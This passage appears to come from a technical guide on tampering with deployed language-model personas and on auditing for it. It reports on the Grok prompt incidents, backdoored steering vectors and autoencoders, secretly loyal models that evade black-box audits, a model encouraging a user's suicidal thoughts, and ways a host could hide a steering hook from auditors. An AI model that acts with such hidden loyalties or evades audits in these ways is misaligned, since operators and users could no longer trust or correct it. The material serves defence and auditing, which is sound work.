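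Chen and colleagues found that larger differences went with larger increases in the trait after fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's activations on the test questions alone, recorded before training, could predict which questions would get more misaligned answers afterwards. This result concerns where a known kind of training will do damage, while Chen's method compares datasets.

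### Preventative steering

A developer who wants to use a dataset despite such a warning can use preventative steering, which adds the trait's vector during training and removes it afterwards. The vector supplies the shift that the model would otherwise learn from the examples. If fitting the examples requires a shift of 7 along the sycophancy vector and a hook already adds 7, training should change the weights little in that direction. Ideally, once the hook is removed, the model is no more sycophantic than it was before training.

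Chen and Arditi tested this in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering* (2025) by teaching Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts from after its original training. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on those facts from about 6% to 93%, but also made it invent more. They then used two kinds of steering to bring invention back to its original level:

| Method | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 93% |
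| Subtracting the vector while the model answers | 37% |
| Adding the vector during training | 79% |

Preventative steering also preserved general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, and did not measurably lower scores when the training data was harmless. MMLU does not test whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested preventative steering on three Qwen and Llama models. Training on examples of sycophancy or hallucination without steering gave trait scores of 89% to 100%. With preventative steering at the highest strength, the scores were still 28% to 95%. This result may be weaker than Chen and Arditi's because Tang and colleagues steered only one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered all of them.

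Steering often affected refusals more than the trait it targeted. On Qwen2.5-7B, steering against hallucination cut the success rate of harmful requests on the HarmBench benchmark from 72.3% to 4.4%, while the hallucination score stayed above 77%. Training on hallucinations seems to have weakened refusals, and steering probably prevented much of that damage.

Steering against sycophancy had mixed effects on safety. On Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench attacks succeeded slightly more often (11.9% compared with 8.2%), but XSTest results improved slightly. On Qwen2.5-14B, compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts rose from 42% to 59%, while HarmBench results did not change overall. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the small differences may be noise. A developer who uses preventative steering should test the finished model on more than one safety benchmark, because the effects of steering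 remain in the weights after the hook is removed.

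## Work out who can use each kind of access

A method of changing a persona is a threat only if somebody can use it on the copy of the model that people talk to. A threat model has to cover the user, operator, host and developer, as well as any cloud provider the host rents machines from, anyone who steals the weights, and suppliers of components such as steering vectors, adapters and sparse autoencoders.

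| Party | Text | Weights | Activations | Likely aim | Best placed to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Their own messages | None | None, unless the host forwards steering fields | Help that the model would normally refuse | Operator, from conversation logs |
| Operator | The system prompt for every customer | A fine-tuning service or an adapter | Only with the host's permission | Higher sales or longer conversations | Host, from the prompt; users, from the replies |
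| Host | Everything the model reads, including the template | Any file it loads | Any, through a hook | Fewer complaints, lower costs, favours for a partner | The host's own staff |
| Cloud provider | Whatever its administrators can reach on the machines | The same | The same | Spying or sabotage, perhaps under government pressure | Host, if it checks its machines |
| Developer staff | The default template, and prompts on the developer's own service | All training | Any, on the developer's own service | Ideology, a grievance, foreign recruitment, an executive's own interests | Colleagues who review changes |
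| Thief of the weights | Stolen copy only | Stolen copy only | Stolen copy only | A model without safeguards, or preparation for an attack on the served copy | Developer, during the theft |
| Component supplier | A template, if the component includes one | An adapter | A vector or sparse autoencoder | Hidden promotion or sabotage | Host, from tests with the component loaded |

Most of the aims are guesses, and a reviewer who knows the companies involved should replace them. The motives for developer staff come from *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on secret modifications of AI systems. The report rates nation-states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely. Nation-states have no row in the table because they would have to act through one of the parties listed, for instance by recruiting an engineer or breaking into the host.

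Banerjee and Aarne worry especially about executives, who can often override security controls, give a business reason for unusual access, and influence any internal review. Their report focuses on poisoned training data, but an executive could use the same authority to have a steering vector loaded.

Insiders also have an advantage over outsiders because they already have passwords and know the systems. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) mentions an intern who allegedly sabotaged a model's training by altering code. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading developers have acknowledged that they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. So a reviewer can't treat an entry as finished just because only the company's own engineers have write access.

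### How control of activations moves

What each party can do depends on who runs the model. The next table lists what people with the right permissions could do to the served copy, even if their contracts forbid it. "All three" means text, weights and activations.

| Party | Closed model on the developer's service | Closed model run by a cloud company | Open-weight model run by a third-party host | Open-weight model run by its operator |
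|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Text | Text | Text | Text |
| Operator | Text, and weights if the service offers fine-tuning | Text, and weights if the service offers fine-tuning | Text, and weights if the host loads its adapters | All three |
| Host | All three (the developer is the host) | All three (the cloud company is the host) | All three | All three (the operator is the host) |
| Cloud provider | Only by breaking into the developer's software | All three, as host | Only by breaking into the host's software | Only by breaking into the operator's software |
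| Developer staff | All three | Changes made before delivery | Changes made before release | Changes made before release |
| Thief of the weights | Nothing directly | Nothing directly | Nothing to steal | Nothing to steal |
| Component supplier | Whatever the developer loads | Whatever the developer or cloud company loads | Whatever the host loads | Whatever the operator loads |

When a developer serves its own model, the same company trains the model, writes its default prompt and runs the serving software. Customers can prompt the model and may be able to fine-tune it, but they can't access its activations. If researchers break a model's safety training by steering its activations, their result therefore shows something about what the developer's staff could do but, as Mishra and colleagues argue, little about what users could do.

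Amazon, for example, runs closed models on its Bedrock service. AWS's *Data protection* explains that the models run in accounts owned and operated by the Bedrock team, with one account per model developer in each region. The developers have no access to these accounts, so an engineer at the developer couldn't add a vector to the running model's activations. But AWS also copies the developer's inference software into the accounts, so it would copy any hook that somebody had hidden in that software before delivery.

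The arrangement also changes who could notice a shift in persona. AWS says that Bedrock does not currently share customers' content with model developers, so the people who know the model's intended character best do not see the conversations in which it might change. Some developers require human review as a condition of access to their models, but Amazon carries it out.

The company that runs the inference is the one that could install a hook, and a reviewer can't identify it from the name on the bill. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own Azure environment, without any connection to OpenAI's services. Claude is also available on Azure, but Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* states that Anthropic operates the inference, even for the version that runs on Azure's machines. A company that buys both models through the same Azure account therefore relies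 on Microsoft's engineers for OpenAI's model and Anthropic's engineers for Claude. InfoQ (2026) reports that this difference keeps causing friction for European customers, who mostly care about where their data goes.

The company that hosts an open-weight model may not have made it. Microsoft's catalogue, for example, includes models from Meta and Mistral. When customers use these models through an API, Microsoft manages the machines and the endpoint, and it doesn't share prompts or replies with the model's maker. Outsiders can prepare a steering vector for an open-weight model, so the main remaining barrier is the host's control over its own servers. *What Can We Actually Steer?* similarly recommends that those who deploy open-weight models secure the interfaces to activations as well as the weights.

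An operator that runs the model itself gains every kind of access the host had. It no longer has to trust another company's engineers, but there is also no other company that might read its system prompt and object. The operator, which profits if customers talk for longer, then has sole control over how agreeable the assistant is, while its users still have only a chat window.

Theft matters mainly for closed models. A thief can't alter the copy that customers use, but can use the stolen copy to find and test a steering vector. Loading that vector into the customers' copy would still take an accomplice at the host or a break-in.

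### Grok in May and July 2025

In the best-documented cases, people inside a company changed a model's persona through text. One version of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on Musk's social network, X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody modified that version's prompt. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic and violated company policy, according to an xAI statement reprinted by VentureBeat.

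Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked it to confirm a baseball player's salary and got an explanation of the claim instead. Reuters reported that X users noticed the same day, a Wednesday. The replies stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of them. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before giving an explanation.

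xAI did have a review process for prompt changes. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that the change had circumvented it. xAI promised further checks on employees and began to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It also said it would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. This was the second such episode, since xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

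Over the 4 July weekend, xAI edited Grok's public instructions to tell the bot not to shy away from politically incorrect claims (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. But xAI blamed a different change, a code update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, which it said had accidentally brought old instructions back into use (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). The update stayed live for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot. According to The Decoder, the old instructions led Grok to mirror the tone of the posts it was answering, even extremist ones.

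That explanation is xAI's own, and we can't tell from the order of events which text caused the July persona. If xAI is right, nobody chose that persona. A threat model for prompts should therefore include accidental changes to the code that assembles them, as well as deliberate edits.

After the July incident, xAI removed the old code and published the new system prompt. It has a public GitHub repository for the prompts of both its chat assistant and its bot on X. But Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noticed that one of the sentences xAI had blamed, "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", never appeared in the history of published prompts. xAI was updating the repository by hand, so readers could see only the prompts it chose to upload, which were not always the ones the bot was using. Willison urged xAI to automate the updates.

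Automatic publication would fix that problem but would not reveal a steering vector. A hook adds the vector inside the model, so the model could behave quite differently from what the published prompt implies, even if that prompt is complete and correct. Golden Gate Claude talked about the bridge without any instruction to do so. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) describes an attacker who controls one component of a provider's serving software. A hook there leaves prompts, weights and sampling unchanged, so an audit of the prompts or the saved weights would not detect it. The paper is about diffusion language models, which write a reply by revising many tokens at once, but the same is true of any model that runs with a hook.

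Grok's users caught both changes quickly because the replies were outrageous and public. They would have had much less to notice if an employee had made Grok slightly more flattering in private chats.

### Supplied components

A supplied steering vector or sparse autoencoder can be compromised, so that it changes the model's behaviour in ways its label doesn't describe. *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (2026) warns of this for steering vectors, and Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) demonstrated it for sparse autoencoders in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*.

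The supplier needs no access to the host's machines, because the host loads the component itself. Ahlers and colleagues found that several of the usual quality scores for a sparse autoencoder could change relatively little when it was compromised, so these scores are not enough to expose a compromised one. They conclude that the threat model should include a sparse autoencoder inserted into a running model, as well as the model itself.

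A host that uses such components should get them from a supplier it can identify and record exactly which file it approved. It should then test the model's behaviour with the component loaded, on many subjects besides the one it is labelled for. Public platforms hold large numbers of ready-made vectors, and *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* reports that many come in file formats that can create arbitrary objects when software loads them. A host can instead accept only files of plain numbers.

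### A counselling assistant on a hosted open model

Suppose a small firm offers a counselling assistant. It writes a system prompt for Llama 3.3 70B and pays a third-party host to run the model. The assistant should be calm and warm, but also disagree with clients when they need it and direct anyone in danger to a human. The firm has bought a ready-made vector for warmth, which the host loads.

The table lists the five most serious ways this persona could change. All the ranks are judgements. An access rank of 1 marks the change that the most people could cause, and a detection rank of 1 marks the change that the firm would find hardest to notice.

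| Change | Access rank | Detection rank | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A client's conversation draws the model out of character | 1 | 4 | A separate check on every reply, with handover to a person |
| Someone at the host adds a steering vector | 4 | 1 | Two-person approval and tamper-proof logs for changes to the serving software |
| The supplied warmth vector does more than its label suggests | 3 | 2 | Tests of the assistant with the vector loaded, or doing without it |
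| Someone at the firm edits the system prompt | 2 | 5 | Enforced review, and an alarm if the live prompt differs from the approved one |
| Someone at the host swaps the weights | 5 | 3 | Signed checksums of the approved files |

When the ranks are added, the first three tie at 5, ahead of the prompt edit at 7 and the swapped weights at 8. The order among those three depends on how likely each is and how many clients it could reach.

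The conversation comes first because it can steer the model without an attacker. Lu and colleagues saw this model drift until it encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts, and a counselling service attracts the kind of conversation that caused the drift. The firm holds the transcripts, but its clients' privacy limits who may read them, so an automatic check has to screen each reply before the client sees it. Activation capping might also help, but the firm would have to ask the host to install a hook, the mechanism covered in the second entry.

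The host's vector comes next because it would reach every client at once. Suppose an engineer at the host wants fewer complaints and adds a weak vector for agreeableness. A client writes that she feels much better and is going to stop taking her medication. The unsteered assistant would have asked whether she had talked to her doctor, but the steered one congratulates her. If the firm investigates, it finds that its system prompt is intact, the weights match Meta's release, and the transcript looks like a mistake any model might make.

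The firm can't inspect the host's serving software, so its protection depends on the contract. The contract can require that two people approve any change to that software, although they could still collude, and that the host keep logs its own engineers can't edit. Banerjee and Aarne recommend strict access controls, tamper-proof logs and programmes against insider threats for AI infrastructure in general. If the host offers attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about what it is running, the firm should ask for that as well.

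The warmth vector is the easiest entry to remove, because a line in the system prompt may work just as well and the firm can read it. If the vector turns out to be worth having, the firm should test whether the assistant agrees with harmful plans or misses warnings, since a vector that favours a warm opening can also weaken refusals.

xAI had a review process for Grok's system prompt, but somebody got round it, so the firm's software should block any prompt that a second person hasn't approved. A program can also compare the text that reaches the host with the approved version, which would have caught both an unauthorised edit and old instructions that came back by accident. This risk ranks as easy to detect only because the firm owns the text and can keep every version.

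Swapping the weights takes the most work, because somebody has to train or find another model that can pass for this one. Banerjee and Aarne regard signed checksums as the most promising defence. A checksum is a short code computed from a file that changes if the file changes even slightly. The firm can compute the correct checksum from the public release, but has to rely on the host to compute the checksum of the files the host is actually serving.

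If the host forwarded steering fields from customers' requests, any client who knew how to send one could steer their own conversation, and the vector would tie for first place on access too. If the firm ran the model itself, the host's two entries would become risks from the firm's own staff.

### Hidden control

People who study these risks disagree about whether control over a model's character is more dangerous when a few people have it or when many do. The clearest case against limiting it to a few comes from research on secret loyalties. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular party's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. That party, called the principal, could be a foreign state, a company executive or another powerful actor.

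*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that somebody must have caused the loyalty on purpose. It describes loyalties as varying in when the model acts and how it chooses what to do. A model might wait for a specific password or look for an opportunity in every conversation. It might take a single planned action or use its own judgement about what would help the principal.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models with a narrow secret loyalty. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage extreme actions when a user held extreme views and acting on them would help one politician. In all other conversations, the models were meant to behave as ordinary assistants. In new conversations that met the condition, each model showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. When a different politician would have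 benefited, each model showed it at most once in 100 conversations.

They then tried five black-box tests, including asking the model directly and writing the start of its answer for it. Each test produced 30 replies per model. Testers who didn't know which politician was involved found nothing, even if they knew what kind of conversation triggered the behaviour. Testers who knew only the politician found the behaviour in at most 17% of replies. Without the politician's name, an automated auditor that held whole conversations with the models also couldn't reliably tell trained models from untrained ones.

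These models are fairly small, with a loyalty trained into the weights, and some results are noisy. When the automated auditor had full information, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking replies in 70% of conversations before the loyalty training and 40% after it. Looking at the training data worked better. Another language model rated samples for concern and picked out the poisoned conversations, though less precisely when they made up a smaller share of the data. This requires access to the training data, which the operator and users of a hosted model don't have.

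Steering could raise the same difficulty. A hook is code, so it can apply a vector only in some conversations. A tester who doesn't know which conversations to try would see the normal persona. A change that is always on should be easier to find. Banerjee and Aarne consider constant political bias the least worrying hidden modification, because testers can reveal it by asking many political questions. That works if the testers think of the right subject, but a test of political views might not reveal a general tendency to agree with people.

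Kwon and colleagues also cite Grok 4, a deployed model that in July 2025 turned out to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said the behaviour was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, it wasn't a secret loyalty, which by definition requires intent. But the case shows that a deployed model can favour its owner before anyone outside the company knows, and that people who discover this can't easily tell whether it was intended.

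### Protective control and open weights

The same write access can also protect users, as activation capping does. *Noise Out, Bias In* describes a provider that reverses the sign of the attacker's method to reduce bias in its model's answers. *What Can We Actually Steer?* suggests using activations to build "watchdog" classifiers that would warn a host when a model drifts towards sycophancy or making things up. A rule that denied hosts access to activations would prevent all of this, and would leave distressed users, for whom drift is most dangerous, among the least protected.

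This is a good argument for giving hosts write access, but a weak one for trusting them to use it unobserved. One host might cap activations to keep a counselling assistant steady, while another steers the assistant to keep clients paying, and both would say they had stabilised the persona. Disclosure would help tell them apart only if someone else could check that the vector does what the host claims.

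Others would rather spread control. When anyone can run a model, no single company can change its character for everyone, and an operator who distrusts one host can use the same weights with another. A rogue engineer at a host with 50 customers can affect only those 50, whereas one at the developer of a popular closed model might affect millions of people. But the developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw a copy that someone is misusing, and a host's filters, like Goodfire's, don't apply to anyone who downloads the weights.

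Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. If that gap holds, a developer that keeps its weights closed can control who uses a given level of capability for only about four months, until an open model matches it. An operator that doesn't trust a closed model's host can switch to an open model that is about four months behind. The estimate covers general capability, not how well open models maintain a persona or what it costs a small firm to run one securely.

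Neither side's preferred arrangement gives control to the user. Open weights move control from developers to hosts and operators, but a client of the counselling service has the same chat window either way. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends that developers restrict access to the training pipeline for everyone, including executives, and that governments buy AI from several vendors and get their testing tools from someone other than the vendor being tested. These recommendations address both worries fairly well. An operator that runs its own model needs an independent check more than most, because nobody outside the firm has a routine reason to look at its prompts, weights or hooks.

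## Check whether the served model has been altered

The counselling firm might suspect that its host has added a vector for agreeableness, but it can't look inside the host's servers. Anyone with an API key can compare the assistant's replies with those of a trusted copy, or ask the model whether it has been altered. Recomputing the replies requires the model's weights, and attestation requires suitable hardware and the host's cooperation.

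| Check | What the checker needs | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare replies | API access and a trusted reference copy | The service differs from the reference on the tested prompts | Steering on other accounts or topics |
| Ask the model | API access | A lead worth following up | Most steering, on current evidence |
| Recompute replies | The weights, the full prompts and preferably the random seeds | A logged reply did not come from the approved setup | Replies outside the sample, and changes smaller than numerical noise |
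| Attestation | Suitable hardware at the host, and software that outsiders can inspect | Which code and files a machine loaded | Anything outside the measurement, and attacks on the hardware |

### Comparing replies with a reference copy

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the comparison as a standard statistical problem. The auditor sends the same prompts, with the same sampling settings, to the service and to a trusted copy, and collects several replies from each. Replies vary even when the model is unaltered, so the auditor checks whether replies from different sources differ more than replies from the same source.

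Their best test measures similarity by counting the positions at which two replies have the same token. Suppose that, out of 50 positions, two reference replies match at 20 on average, two service replies match at 22, and a reference reply and a service reply match at 15. The test statistic is 20 + 22 − 2 × 15 = 12. To judge whether 12 is large, the auditor shuffles all the replies into two random groups many times and recalculates the statistic each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 12 or more, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

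With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the model had been fine-tuned on code and the prompts came from Wikipedia. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models, at less than $1 each, and found that 11 differed from Meta's weights. The test doesn't identify the cause, so a host could fail it after only compressing the weights to save memory.

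The reference copy needs the same system prompt and chat template as the served model. The firm can arrange this for an open-weight model, but a client who has only the chat window can't. With a closed model, an operator can use the service's own earlier replies as the reference. This would reveal a new change but not one that was there from the start.

Recent work mostly concerns hosts that bill for one model and secretly send requests to a cheaper one. *KBF* (2026) reports detecting all 155 substitutions tested across 16 endpoints, without wrongly flagging any of the 16 genuine ones. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) covers fine-tuned and jailbroken models as well as replacements. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also estimates what fraction of requests a service sends elsewhere.

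A host may substitute the model on only some requests. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) evaluated two older tests, including a version of Gao's, on a host that swapped the model on 10% of requests. With 200 requests, neither test had any power once its threshold allowed for differences between honest hosts, such as temperature, repetition penalties and default system prompts.

The paper's own method scores how surprising each reply would be if it came from the claimed model, adjusts a single temperature until the batch's average score is typical for that model, and counts the replies that still look unusually surprising. When 10% of replies came from a substitute model, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged endpoints that served only the claimed model at most 6.9% of the time. In its worst setting, where the substitute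 was the previous release of the same model, it almost never detected the substitution.

Neither Gao nor Mei tested steering. A weak vector applied to every conversation might be harder to detect than a substitute model, because it would shift all the replies together, and Mei's method is designed to tolerate some shifts of that kind. Auditing a persona also requires a stricter standard of honesty. Mei's method flagged one endpoint in 79% to 99% of audits because the host added its own system prompt. This is a false alarm for a customer who only wants to confirm that they got the model they paid for, but someone auditing a persona would want to know about the added prompt.

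### How many prompts a comparison takes

An auditor can instead compare the rate of one behaviour, such as congratulating a client who plans to stop taking medication. Suppose the reference copy does this in 1% of replies and the served model in 3%. The number of prompts needed in each arm is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference between them. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for two-sided 5% significance and 80% power. With p = 0.02 and d = 0.02, n is 768, so the auditor needs to send about 770 prompts to the service and another 770 to the reference. The auditor would expect about 8 congratulations from the reference and 23 from the service.

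That is feasible, but it covers only one behaviour. An auditor who tested 20 unrelated behaviours at the same 5% level would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, so each test would need a stricter threshold and more prompts.

Targeted steering is much harder to detect. If the hook runs for only one client in ten, the average rate across all clients is 1.2%, and the formula gives about 43,000 prompts per arm. With 770, the test would raise an alarm about 7% of the time, hardly more often than if nobody were steering. These figures assume that the auditor's accounts are as likely to be steered as anyone else's. If the host leaves those accounts alone, both arms run the same model, and no number of prompts will reveal the steering.

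Steering by topic causes the same problem. If the hook runs only when a client mentions medication, 770 prompts about medication may be enough to detect it, but no number of prompts about sleep or exam nerves would be. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Gao's test to unofficial resellers of well-known models, cautions that a pass applies only to the evaluated samples and doesn't certify the service.

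The firm can partly avoid this problem by using real conversations. It already has the replies its clients received, so it can give the same messages to a reference copy of the model and compare the replies topic by topic. The host can't remove a vector's effect from replies it has already sent. Clients would have to consent to this use of their conversations, or the firm would have to run the reference copy itself.

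### Asking the model whether someone is steering it

Asking a model whether it has been altered takes little effort, and in some experiments models have answered correctly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) made vectors for ordinary words such as "dust" and "poetry" and added them to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models. He told each model that he might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. To succeed, the model had to report the injection before mentioning the word, and then identify the concept.

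Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injected concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. The production models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, although a true rate of up to about 3% could produce that result. In one failure, the injected concept was "ocean", and Opus wrote that it detected nothing and then that the ocean remained calm.

If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, asking the model ten times would detect an injection at least once in 89% of cases. The attempts aren't independent, because some concepts went undetected even at strengths that were enough for others. The person asking also has to explain the experiment. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the injection.

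A model's activations may show signs of an injection that its answers deny. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues found such signs in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, whose answers normally denied any injection. Giving it a document that argued AI introspection is possible raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9% and false alarms by only 0.6 points. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), removing the direction that drives refusals raised Gemma 3 27B's detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. An outside auditor can give a model the document, but removing the refusal direction requires write access.

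A steered model sometimes corrects itself unprompted. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models off topic and looked for replies that broke off with a remark like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question. Llama 3.3 70B, the counselling firm's model, did this in 3.8% of cases. Such a remark in a transcript is worth investigating, but its absence is very weak evidence that the model hasn't been steered.

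Training can make detection much more reliable. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned adapters for seven open-weight models, using vectors for 500 concepts. In half the detection examples, the model had to name the injected concept. The rest were controls, such as random noise or no vector. Fonseca Rivera and Africa then tested models on 121 new concepts, and on whether steering could make them give a particular wrong answer to a factual question. The table shows results for the five models given both tests.

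| Model | Detection before training | Detection after | Steered to wrong answer before | Steered to wrong answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

No model raised a false alarm on clean inputs in the main test, though Gemma did so 4% to 6% of the time in a smaller one. But all five models became easier to steer after they were trained to detect steering. This is partly because the untrained models often produced gibberish under strong steering, which doesn't count as the intended wrong answer, while the trained ones stayed fluent. Training also raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen 2.5 32B complied with without steering from 1% to 23%, and lowered Gemma's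 score on a set of maths problems from 82.8% to 13.0%.

An attacker could also evade the detector. It learned to recognise directions similar to difference-of-means vectors, and detected only 1% of vectors of the same size made by principal component analysis, another common way of finding a direction. On Gemma, it missed nearly all vectors below strength 1. The host also decides whether to load the adapter.

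All these experiments injected concepts or pushed the model off its task, so they provide little evidence about slight changes in character. The altered activations also produce the answer to the auditor's question, and a hook could turn off whenever someone asks about steering. If the model answers that it is being steered, the auditor has reason to investigate further, but a denial doesn't rule out steering.

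### Recomputing a sample of replies

Someone who holds the weights can check an individual reply by working out what the approved model would have written. Sampling is random, but the randomness comes from a seed, a number that fixes every random draw. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use this to check replies one token at a time:

1. The operator sends a seed with the request, and the server uses it to generate the reply.
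2. The verifier runs the approved model over the prompt and the finished reply in a single pass, which is faster than writing the reply.
3. At each token, the verifier adds the random numbers from the seed to the logits and sees which token comes out highest.
4. If the reply contains a different token, the verifier records how far that token fell short.

Suppose the next word could be "good", with a logit of 4.6, or "wonderful", with a logit of 5.0. The seed adds 0.9 to the first and 0.1 to the second, for totals of 5.5 and 5.1, so a server running the unaltered model must write "good". A steering vector that raised the logit for "wonderful" by 0.5 would bring its total to 5.6, and the server would write "wonderful" instead. The verifier would record a gap of 0.4, the difference between the two original totals.

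Small gaps also occur on servers running the unaltered model. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order may depend on how many other requests are in the batch. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a Qwen model that always took the most probable token gave 80 different outputs when run 1,000 times on the same prompt. The verifier therefore needs to know how large the gaps get when the model is unaltered, and flag only larger ones.

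In the paper's own tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest machines. The method could separate a model compressed to 4 bits from an honest one almost perfectly within 300 tokens, while subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000. When the tests allowed for a wider range of honest hardware, the standard score could no longer detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 on one model. The paper didn't test steering, but the same variation between honest machines could probably mask the effect of a weak steering vector.

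A verifier can reduce the noise by using the same hardware and software as the host. *EigenAI* (2026) goes further and controls the whole system so that honest runs match bit for bit, which would make any difference suspicious. Routine recomputation also seems practical, since *VeriLLM* (2025) puts verification at about 1% of the computation needed for inference.

Recomputation detects targeted steering much better than a general comparison does, because it can use real conversations. If a host steers one conversation in 100, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one steered conversation. The verifier should score each conversation separately, because pooling them would dilute the evidence. Weak steering in a short conversation may still go undetected.

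If the host doesn't support seeds, the operator can send test requests at temperature zero, which removes the random draw. But a host that wanted to hide the hook could recognise those requests and turn it off.

### Activation fingerprints

A host can also supply a fingerprint, a few numbers computed from the activations behind each token. The verifier recomputes the activations and compares them with the fingerprint. With fingerprints, Karvonen and colleagues needed two tokens to detect 4-bit compression. *TOPLOC* (2025) uses similar fingerprints that are more than 1,000 times smaller than the activations. It lists undisclosed system prompts and fine-tuning among the changes that users need protection from.

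Fingerprints show that the approved model produces certain activations when it reads the reply, but not that it wrote the reply. A host could generate a reply with steering, run the unsteered model over the finished text, and submit those fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a host using a cheaper model would lose its savings this way. The weakness matters more for steering than for the problem fingerprints were designed to solve, because someone who steers a persona isn't trying to save on computing and may accept the extra pass. Checking tokens against a seed the operator chose doesn't have this gap.

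A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation was done correctly, without revealing its private inputs. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes how the host publishes a commitment to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them, and proves that those weights and a declared architecture turn a given input into a given output. An undeclared vector inside that computation should make the proof fail. Systems differ in what else the proof covers, and the auditor still has to know that the committed weights are the approved ones. Generating the proofs is too slow to be practical for now. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion parameters.

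### What attestation has to cover

Attestation lets an outsider check which software a machine has loaded, without relying on the model's replies. As software loads into a protected part of the machine, the hardware computes a hash of it, a checksum designed to be very hard to forge. The hardware then signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer, and the outsider compares the signed hash with the one they expect.

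A hash of the weights alone would not detect a hook, because a hook leaves the weight files unchanged. The firm also has to be able to trust the code that computes the hash. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a chain in which the hardware measures an open-source server, which then hashes the private weights it loads. A verifier can trust that hash only because the hardware has attested to the server's code.

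For a persona, the signed statement has to cover everything that can change the replies:

| What to measure | What could go unnoticed without it |
|---|---|
| Weights and adapters | A different or fine-tuned model, or a vector stored as a bias |
| Serving software, with every plug-in and library | A hook |
| Configuration, including the chat template and sampling defaults | An instruction added by the template, or a setting that switches steering on |
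| System prompt | An unauthorised edit, or old instructions that have come back into use |
| Vector and sparse autoencoder files, with layers and strengths | A substituted vector, or an approved one at a higher strength |

Even this list would miss a vector sent in a request. vLLM-Lens receives its vectors this way, so they could change the model's activations even if every file on the server matched. The approved software should therefore either reject request fields that carry vectors or log them. The measurement also has to include files the server loads after it starts.

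Attestation identifies the software but can't show that it is harmless. Somebody has to read the code to check that it contains no hook, or only the one the firm agreed to. If the firm approves the warmth vector, attestation will confirm that the approved file is in use, even if the vector also makes the assistant miss warnings.

### What hosts offer today

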